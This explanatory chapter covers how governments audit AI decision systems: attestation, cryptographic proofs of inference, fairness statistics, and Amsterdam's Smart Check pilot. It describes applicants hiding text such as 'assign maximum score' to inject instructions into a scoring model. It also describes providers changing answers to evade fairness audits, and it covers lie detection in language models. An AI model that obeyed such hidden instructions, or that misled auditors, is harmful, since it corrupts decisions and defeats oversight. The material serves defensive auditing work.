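If the vendor of a closed model won't share its weights, auditors and independent laboratories can't re-run the disability summary that described the claimant's back pain as "mild". The vendor can still provide evidence that the approved model produced it. With remote attestation, a chip in the data centre signs a report of the software it loaded. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the vendor proves that running the approved weights on this prompt produces this reply.

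Neither method shows that a decision was fair or right. If the approved model wrote "mild" about a woman who can't stand for five minutes, the vendor could supply a valid report or proof for that summary too.

### How a chip vouches for its software

Some processors, including ones made by Intel and AMD, can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area's memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event page from the research organisation FAR.AI, some AI chips also support remote attestation.

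When the protected area starts up, the processor calculates a hash, called the measurement, of the software and settings it loads. The measurement must also cover the weights and the hidden instructions to reveal changes to them. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key, and the manufacturer's certificates let an auditor confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The auditor then compares the measurement with the one for the approved configuration.

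A report can have a valid signature and still be out of date. The vendor might load the approved model on Monday, save the signed report, then switch to a cheaper model and send the same report again on Friday. To prevent this, the auditor sends a new random number with each request, and the processor includes it in what it signs. Monday's report would have the wrong number on Friday, so the auditor would reject it.

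Attestation works even if the model chooses its words at random, because nobody has to reproduce the text. But the measurement only describes the protected area at launch, so it would not change if an attacker later exploited a bug in the approved software.

### A design for scoring grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a funding agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the declared rubric on the file they sent.

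When it adopts the policy, the agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and puts the list in a public log. It then can't quietly change the rubric after seeing who has applied. For each proposal, the system produces a signed record that Bicakci calls an attested evaluation bundle:

```
proposal     hash of the original file
             hash of the cleaned text
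model input  hash of the instructions, rubric and cleaned text
launch       measurement of the model, rubric, prompt template and
             software, with the processor's signed report
result       scores and written reasons, and their hash
time         from an outside timestamping service
signature    from a key that exists only inside the protected area
```

Suppose a physicist's proposal scores 61 when the cut-off is 65, and she appeals. The auditor hashes the file in the agency's submission system, checks that the hash matches the first entry, and then checks the measurement against the public list. If someone inside the agency had changed the score from 67 to 61 after the model produced it, the signature check would fail. The auditor can check all this without seeing the weights or the rubric.

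The agency might also run the model ten times on her proposal and log only the lowest score. An auditor could detect this if the protected software numbered its runs, because the log would have gaps.

Applicants can also cheat by hiding text such as "assign maximum score" in white on a white page or in the file's metadata. A human reviewer wouldn't notice it, but the model might read it as an instruction. In Bicakci's design, a cleaning program extracts the visible text and removes invisible characters. It also looks for phrases that resemble commands and lists anything suspicious in a report that goes into the bundle. An appeal board can therefore see whether the agency removed a trick or part of the real proposal.

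The cleaning program will make mistakes. A proposal to study hidden instructions could trigger it, because the proposal would have to quote some. An inventive applicant could also word a command in a way the program misses, and Bicakci accepts that no set of rules can cover every hiding place.

The cleaning also takes place outside the protected area. If the program dropped the page with the physicist's preliminary results, the processor would still sign a valid report on the scoring of the incomplete proposal. To catch this, the auditor has to rerun the cleaning program on the original file and check the result against the second hash, which should be easy because the program follows fixed rules.

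Anyone who relies on the bundle has to trust the chip manufacturer to guard its keys, since a thief could use them to forge reports. They also have to trust the service that checks the reports and the chip's built-in software, which is meant to keep intruders out. Bicakci acknowledges that a hostile state might defeat these protections, and suggests using chips from several manufacturers for high-stakes decisions. Whoever keeps the public list must also be trustworthy. Bicakci prefers an independent body, because if the agency kept the list itself, it would control the standard it is audited against.

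Bicakci describes a design but reports no tests of a working version, so its speed and cost are unknown. The main component exists in a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected area on Intel processors, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model and its instructions.

### How a proof of inference works

A proof of inference uses the commitments and zero-knowledge techniques described earlier for a secret tax program, so it doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer's honesty. But the proof has to cover the billions of calculations a language model performs for every token.

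The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The auditor has to get this commitment from someone other than the vendor, such as a regulator that has examined the model. Otherwise the vendor could run a cheaper model and supply that model's commitment with a valid proof.

The vendor then replaces the model's rounding arithmetic with exact whole numbers. A proof needs a single correct result, and whole numbers, unlike rounded ones, add up to the same total in any order. Solberg (2026) describes Sable, a system in which every weight is a whole number between −127 and 127 with a known scale. A weight of 0.0437 might become 45, on a scale where 1,024 stands for 1. Sable also specifies how to round each intermediate result, so a given prompt and random seed have exactly one correct reply.

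Next, the vendor proves that it calculated each layer of the model correctly. Most of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking such a product is much easier than computing it. Suppose A holds the numbers for two tokens, B holds the weights, and the vendor claims that multiplying them gives C:

```
    A             B              C
 1    2        5    6        19   22
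 3    4        7    8        43   50

random numbers: 2 and 3

B:              2×5  + 3×6  =  28      2×7  + 3×8  =  38
A times those:  1×28 + 2×38 = 104      3×28 + 4×38 = 236
C:              2×19 + 3×22 = 104      2×43 + 3×50 = 236
```

The last two lines agree, so C is probably correct. If the vendor had claimed 23 instead of 22, the first total for C would have been 107. The check saves no work on tables this small, but for tables with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary multiplication takes 125 billion steps and the check takes 75 million.

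A vendor that knew the random numbers beforehand could invent a wrong table that passes the check. The software therefore calculates them from a hash of everything the vendor has already committed to, which also means no auditor has to be online to choose them.

Sable uses a more elaborate version of this check, called sumcheck, in which the auditor doesn't need the tables. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a whole table to a claim about one random combination of its entries, and the vendor opens just enough of the commitment to confirm the second claim. For operations such as rounding, the vendor proves that every input-output pair appears in a fixed list. The proof works backwards through the model, turning a claim about the reply into a claim about the last layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, and so on until it reaches the prompt.

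The auditor needs the prompt, the reply, the commitment and the proof, but not the weights or an expensive chip. If the prompt includes a claimant's medical file, these proofs don't hide it from the auditor.

### What FlashProve and Sable prove

On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU, proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

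Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Ticong says in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this compares proving with processing a prompt, so the ratio should be lower for requests with long replies, which take longer to generate.

Solberg tested Sable on open-weight models with 30 to 32 billion weights. One GPU proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds, which would cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

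| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default, or every token under a looser test | Every token, the random choices and where the reply stops |
| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden | Recoverable from about 19,000 proofs |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
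| Checking time without parallel processing | 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time | 72–94 times prompt processing in standard software | 41–50 times the same calculation in Sable's own software |

The most important difference for a government decision is how much of the reply a proof covers. By default, FlashProve proves that one token was the model's top choice after the preceding text. For a 300-token summary, such a proof could confirm the last token and leave the other 299 unverified. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts some that weren't the model's top choice. Ticong notes that passing this test doesn't establish how the text was generated. If the model rated "mild" and "moderate" almost equally, someone could swap one for the other and the summary might still pass.

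FlashProve also can't detect when someone has cut a reply short. A summary might read "The claimant can walk 200 metres, but only with a frame." If someone deleted the last five words, the rest would pass as a complete reply. Sable would reject the shortened reply because its proof covers the rule for when the model stops writing.

Sable also covers the random choices. It calculates the random seed partly from a number that the client sends, so a vendor can't try several seeds and keep the reply it prefers. But an agency that is itself the client could try several numbers until the model recommends a refusal. To prevent this, a court or auditor should supply the number, or the agency should commit to it before the claim arrives.

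FlashProve has the advantage of keeping the weights secret, which a vendor of a closed model will insist on. It doesn't hide the model's architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a random part of the committed weights, in encoded form. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out all the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable in its present form only for open-weight models.

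Sable's proofs also require the client to see the entire text that the model received, including any instructions the vendor added. A vendor that wants to keep those instructions secret can't use Sable, so an agency should settle in the contract whether the vendor will disclose them.

The software that checks a proof may have bugs too. FlashProve's researchers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol, but according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. They supply a slower checker written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. An auditor with an important case could run both. Sable's protocol has no machine-checked proof yet.

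Agencies can't simply order these proofs from a vendor. Ticong reports that FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial Claude services. Another company, Attestable, reports proving 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model, but Infobae notes that Attestable hasn't published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that the company's announcement doesn't name its proof system, so outsiders can't assess how secure it is. Public agencies should not rely on a proof whose method they can't examine.

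### How quickly the cost has fallen

In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token, though newer hardware may explain some of the gain. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still proposed methods with weaker guarantees in exchange for speed. One of them was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for a model with 7 billion weights. In April, Bicakci judged proofs for models with tens of billions of weights too slow to use and chose attestation partly for that reason. FlashProve and Sable have since made that judgement out of date for short texts.

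Long texts are still a problem. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 words, and Sable's longest test was about 12,000 words. A 300-page medical file could contain 100,000 words. The agency would have to split it into sections, have the model summarise each one, and check that no section was missing.

### The integer version makes different choices

These proofs concern the integer version of a model, which doesn't always choose the same words as the original. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on nearly 300,000 next-token predictions from a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and they agreed on 86.3%. Versions compressed to 8 bits by two common methods agreed with the original on 95.5% and 93.9%, so Sable's integer version disagreed with the original more than twice as often as either of them.

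A different token can be just as good. Accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems. But the integer version can differ from the original in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. On the mathematics problems, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers by reasoning step by step, while the integer version began 527 that way. If an agency had tested whether officials could quickly read the original's summaries, the results might not apply to the integer version.

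FlashProve has the same difficulty. The researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version of Llama 4 Maverick with the integer version's choices, and none matched at every token. A vendor therefore can't serve the ordinary model and later prove its exact replies with the integer version. An honest vendor that tried this would fail the strict test, as would a cheating one.

The agency has to use the integer version for real cases, and the auditor has to test the same version for accuracy and fairness. If officials read summaries from the original model while the vendor proved what the integer version would have written, the proofs would not cover what the officials read.

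The integer version needn't be slow to run. With one request at a time, Sable's software generated 27.5 tokens a second, compared with 25.3 for an 8-bit version of the model in standard software. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. The slower prompt processing would matter more to an agency that submits long files.

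*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer version. Song is an independent researcher, and the project has no connection to Anthropic despite its name. The vendor serves the model with its normal rounding arithmetic and records intermediate results. Afterwards, it proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct to within the rounding error of each step. The vendor can keep both its weights and its hidden instructions secret.

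The sampling makes the guarantee much weaker. Under the default settings, a vendor could get just under half of the calculations wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens in a reply, and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch vendors that swap or compress the whole model, because those shortcuts affect most of the calculations. The check would not reliably catch someone who changed "moderate" to "mild". Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation, and would still let a vendor change nearly 30 tokens of a 300-token summary. Song also tested much smaller models than FlashProve did. Proving a reply from one of them, with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

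### Proving 100,000 decisions

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, each with a prompt and reply totalling 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. At Sable's 6.4 cents each, proving them all would cost $6,400. The work would take one GPU 107 days, so the agency would probably rent several. The proofs would fill about 14 terabytes, and checking them would take one processor core about 22 days. If each case were 16,384 tokens long, the cost would rise to about $27,500 at the same hourly price.

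The agency would need an open-weight model, because 100,000 Sable proofs would be far more than needed to reveal a secret one. But with open weights, an auditor can re-run the integer version of the model and get exactly the same reply. At Solberg's ratio, re-running all 100,000 cases would cost only $130 to $160. The proofs are worth the extra money if people who don't trust the auditor need to check cases themselves. For example, a claimant's lawyer could check a proof on an ordinary computer without obtaining the model or renting a GPU.

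With a closed model, the agency would need something like FlashProve. Proving 100,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 11 days, but those requests would be much shorter than the ones in the estimate above.

The agency could avoid most of this work by demanding proofs for only a random sample of cases. Suppose the vendor secretly uses a cheaper model for 1,000 of the 100,000 cases. If the agency demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen cases, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 1,000. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost $19.20.

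For this to work, the agency has to commit to every prompt and reply before anyone draws the sample, using a method like the labour inspectorate's. The vendor must not know in advance which cases the agency will pick, or it could use the proper model only for those. The agency also has to count a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise the vendor could report a technical fault whenever the sample included a case it had handled with the cheaper model.

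A sample is much less likely to catch rare cheating. If someone tampered with only ten summaries, 300 random proofs would have about a 3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 26,000 proofs and cost about $1,660. If the concern is that an insider targeted particular people, proving every case may well be worth $6,400.

A claimant outside the sample gets no evidence about her own summary. But if she appeals, the vendor can still produce a proof for it months later, provided the vendor has kept the weights and the agency has kept the prompt, seed and reply.

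## Testing whether a learned model decides accurately and fairly

A vendor can prove that the approved model handled every case even if that model is wrong one time in five. To measure its error rate, an auditor has to test it on cases with known outcomes.

The auditor should start with a claim specific enough to test, such as "the model omits a diagnosis from fewer than 1% of files" rather than "the summaries are accurate." The auditor then needs files for which the correct answers are reliably known. For the disability summaries, two doctors could each list the diagnoses in a file without seeing the model's version, and a third could settle any disagreement. Past decisions are a poor substitute, because a model that copied officials' mistakes would be scored as accurate.

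The auditor also has to choose in advance which groups to compare. These should include groups the law protects and any others for which the model might do worse, such as people whose files are partly handwritten. An auditor who searches through 20 groups, testing each at 95% confidence, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference even if the model treats everyone alike. The comparison requires data on who belongs to which group, which the agency may not have. The auditor needs this data even if the model's inputs leave out ethnicity, because an address can stand in for it.

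The agency should test the model on the kinds of files officials handle, and it has to repeat the test whenever the model, its hidden instructions or the mix of applicants changes.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no omissions. If the model omitted a diagnosis from 1% of files, the chance of finding no omissions in 300 would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In an agency with 100,000 claims a year, nearly 1,000 summaries could still be faulty. Lowering the 1% limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 files without an omission. A single omission among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

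Comparing two groups takes more cases. Suppose the auditor wants to be able to tell an error rate of 10% in one group from 15% in another:

```
cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10×0.90 + 0.15×0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²
                = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025
                ≈ 680
```

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, so if there is no real difference, the test will find one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance that the test will detect a gap of this size if it exists. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so telling 10% from 12.5% would take about 2,500 cases per group.

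With only 100 cases per group, the auditor would detect the gap between 10% and 15% about one time in five, so an agency that reports "no significant difference" from such a small test has shown very little. If only 5% of claimants belong to a minority, a simple random sample would have to include 13,600 people to reach 680 from that minority, so the auditor should sample each group separately.

### Outcomes that nobody investigated

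Reliable outcome data are especially hard to get for fraud scores, because an agency usually learns that a claim was wrong only if someone investigates it. Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, investigates the 1,000 with the highest scores and finds that 300 were overpaid. It knows that 30% of its investigations found an overpayment, but not what share of all overpayments the score caught. That share is 63% (300 of 480) if 2% of the other 9,000 claims were overpaid, but 25% (300 of 1,200) if 10% were.

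The missing outcomes can also distort training. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of them overpaid. Investigators have checked 500 claims in one district and found 50 overpayments, and checked 100 in the other and found 10. If a developer treats every unchecked claim as correct, the model will learn that overpayments are five times as common in the heavily checked district. The agency will then send more investigators there and find more overpayments, which will seem to confirm the model. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) describes the same loop in predictive policing, where more officers in an area lead to more arrests for minor offences.

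The Dutch police used the Criminality Anticipation System (CAS) to forecast where crime would occur. CAS gathered no data itself and relied on reported crimes, according to a parliamentary exchange between the MP El Abassi and the justice minister Van Weel (2026). If residents of one area report a smaller share of burglaries than people elsewhere, such a system will underestimate burglary there.

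An agency can estimate how many wrong claims the model misses by investigating a random sample of those it scores low. If the agency samples 300 of 9,000 low-scoring claims and all 300 prove correct, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 90 of the 9,000 are wrong. Because this means investigating people whom nobody suspects, the agency should use the lightest check that can establish whether a claim is correct, and keep paying them in the meantime.

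### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose an auditor has complete outcomes for two groups of 1,000 claimants. In group A, 10% of claims are wrong, and in group B, 20%. In both groups, the model catches 60% of the wrong claims, and half of the people it flags have a wrong claim.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong claims the model flags | 60 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
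| Correct claims the model flags | 60 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 50% | 50% |
| Share of innocent people the model flags | 60 of 900 = 6.7% | 120 of 800 = 15% |

The agency could truthfully say that the model catches the same share of wrong claims in both groups and that a flagged claim is equally likely to be wrong in either group. An innocent person in group B could reply that the model is more than twice as likely to flag her as it is to flag an innocent person in group A.

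Better programming can't remove this conflict. Let p be the share of claims that are wrong, v the share of flags that are justified, and c the share of wrong claims the model catches. Then:

```
share of innocent people flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

group A:   0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6 =  6.7%
group B:   0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6 = 15.0%
```

If v and c are the same in both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless every flag is justified or the model catches no wrong claims. The agency could lower group B's figure to 6.7% by flagging fewer people there. But if half of those flags were still justified, it would catch only about 27% of group B's wrong claims, compared with 60% of group A's.

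### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a fair model for screening welfare applications. Normally a caseworker screens each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

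Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that the city consulted, persuaded it to drop some variables. The council still opposed the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

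Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results, and its figures for the first model show the conflict between fairness measures:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
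| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of innocent applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the share of flags that were wrong suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged across groups, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

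To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western nationality and submitting a faulty application. In tests, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. But the two groups differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, also grew.

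In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 the responsible city official ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

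Investigations probably increased because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 male applicants and 12.2% of 800 female applicants. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike.

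Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about another year of testing. No test could have proved that, but a larger one could have shown the most the gap was likely to be. The city instead went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the city had chosen a process with its own bias. His criticism is fair, but the model also led to more people being investigated without finding problems more reliably, so it had no obvious advantage over the caseworkers.

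The public record of the experiment is misleading. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still states that it can judge applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. The pilot contradicted both claims, but an auditor relying on the register would not learn this.

### Which measure a government should equalise

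Some people argue that the model should flag the same share of every group because past investigators may have created the recorded differences between groups. But if the differences are real, this rule forces the agency to investigate more innocent people in one group or overlook more wrong claims in the other.

Another view is that flags should be equally likely to be justified for every group. If 60% of flags are justified for men but only 40% for women, an official who treats all flags alike will wrongly suspect flagged women more often than flagged men. Amsterdam rejected this measure as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

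People who care most about innocent applicants want them all to face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever their group. Amsterdam's measure was close to this, but it divided each group's wrong flags by all of the group's applicants instead of only the innocent ones, which made the first model's bias look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among innocent applicants, the risk was 70% higher for those who weren't Dutch.

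Missed cases can matter more than wrong flags. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports on a government inspection of an algorithm that the Dutch justice system used to predict reoffending. The inspectors considered its most serious error to be underestimating the risk, which could have endangered the public. Researchers had also warned in 2020 that its use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. An audit that checked for only one of these problems would have missed the other.

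Some critics reject the whole exercise. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, argued that correcting for nationality would not protect migrant women, and that correcting for nationality and gender would not protect migrant women in particular postcodes. Amnesty International opposes any use of AI for such decisions. Hilde Weerts suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks in reply why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody in Amsterdam had systematically tried to correct.

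The right measure depends on what happens to the people a model flags. If they get a home visit, the risk to innocent people should count most. If they get extra help, the agency should care more about whether the model finds needy people equally well in each group. Elected representatives should choose the measure before anyone sees the results, and the agency should publish the other measures too. Amsterdam's council members learned about Smart Check only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

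### What each level of access can reveal

An auditor with black-box access can send a model cases and observe its answers. This is enough to measure error rates, compare groups, and test whether changing one fact, such as an applicant's address, changes the answer. But if the model mishandles an unusual combination of facts, the auditor will discover this only by testing that combination.

Access to the model's internals can show what drives the answers. Smart Check's design was easy to interpret, so journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would evaluate them. A language model's billions of weights are much harder to interpret, but patterns in its internal calculations can sometimes show that it is deliberately giving a false answer.

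Only data and documents can show where a model's training labels came from. The city admitted that Smart Check's labels were open to subjective interpretation, which querying the model would not have revealed. Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose a checklist of 56 criteria covering a system's data, model, code and wider use, and an auditor would need internal records to assess many of them. These records can be slow to obtain; Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code for Rotterdam's welfare score.

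Privacy rules can also limit what an auditor receives. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that reducing or anonymising individual records could make fairness estimates unreliable. Amsterdam avoided sharing such records by running the journalists' tests itself and returning only totals for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

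Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access, data and compute can replace one another in an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each network could make, how much of the audited model it could access, and the network's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

In one task, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups, using 1,650 small models trained on artificial data. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest auditors. Using a larger auditor cut it by 2 to 10 points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the difference in approval rates is a difference between averages of the model's answers,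 so it can be estimated from those answers alone.

In another task, the auditor asked about one case and had to detect whether the developer had reported the model's answer to a different one. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditor did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. It did better when it could see the model's numerical score, and better still when it could see the internal calculations.

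Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They scored each auditor by how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 example replies and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one layer of its internal calculations. But auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

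An auditor who wants to compare approval rates between groups should therefore usually ask for more cases before asking for the model's weights. The result is less helpful for measuring accuracy, because each extra case in an accuracy test needs a trustworthy outcome, while approval rates can be compared without knowing who deserved approval. The fairness task also used small artificial models, so the figures may not carry over to a real benefits system.

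### What the Dutch audit office found

National audit offices usually have a legal right to see government records, so they can examine much more than a model's answers. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit worked with government organisations to develop a set of basic requirements for algorithms, since the government had none. The court grouped the requirements under governance, model and data, privacy, IT management and ethics, then applied them to nine algorithms.

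Three of the nine algorithms examined in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) met the requirements. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and the third checks benefit payments. The court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that auditors picked the nine through a risk analysis, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

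Many of the failures had little to do with statistics. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, a problem that a purely black-box test would have missed. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked correctly, which created a risk of discrimination. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system, CAS, for bias.

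The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court found the responses of the police and the migration service worrying. The police used CAS for another three and a half years. When they dropped it in December 2025, they said its value was unclear because it had never had clear goals or measurable criteria for success (NL Times, *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*). Without these, nobody could have tested whether CAS succeeded.

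The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

*Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a wider survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, covered 433 AI systems reported by 70 organisations, including 167 experimental systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The Court concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, as they do under the US rules.

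The Court examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The Court's report on the justice ministry for 2025 covers another police algorithm, iTrechter. At three a year, the Court would need more than 140 years to examine 433 systems. Its audits can pressure agencies to keep better controls, but agencies have to arrange most of the testing themselves.

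### Audits the provider cannot recognise

A provider may answer an auditor's questions differently from the public's. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) show in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that changing only a few answers can be enough to hide unfairness. If an auditor compares approval rates using 200 men and 200 women, changing the answer for one woman moves the women's approval rate by half a percentage point, so the provider can hide one percentage point of the gap between men and women by changing two answers.

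The researchers propose hiding the test cases in a longer list:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a list of, say, 2,000 cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and publishes a commitment to the answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 cases at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. Among the 400, the auditor includes some cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public service. If the provider has altered any of these, the auditor will notice.

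The retrieval in step 3 uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the list has five answers and the auditor wants the fourth:

```
provider's answers      1   0   1   1   0
auditor's selection     0   0   0   1   0
multiply each pair      0   0   0   1   0     total: 1
```

The auditor encrypts the selection with a method that lets the provider multiply and add the numbers without decrypting them. The provider returns an encrypted total that only the auditor can read. Every answer goes into the calculation, so the provider can't tell which one the auditor wanted. For a 128-megabyte database, the exchange took about 28 milliseconds per query.

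Since any case might be in the sample, the provider has to alter answers throughout the list. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a model trained on data from COMPAS, the American reoffending score. To hide half of the model's racial gap, a provider that knew the 1,389 test cases would have to change 39 answers. If the test cases were hidden among 2,778, it would have to change 156. If the auditor knew 50 of the answers and the provider couldn't recognise 80% of those cases, hiding the test cases would raise the auditor's chance of catching the provider from 68% to 90%.

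The method works poorly when one group is very small or the gap is slight. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The provider also knows the full list, so it could run a fairer model on it than the one it uses for the public. The auditor would then have to rely on the known answers, or on proof that the audited model is the deployed one.

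If an agency logs every output, it is simpler for an auditor to compare groups using the model's logged answers in real cases. The vendor supplied those answers before anyone chose the test sample. The hidden sample is more useful to an outside regulator who can't obtain the logs.

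## Measuring what human review adds

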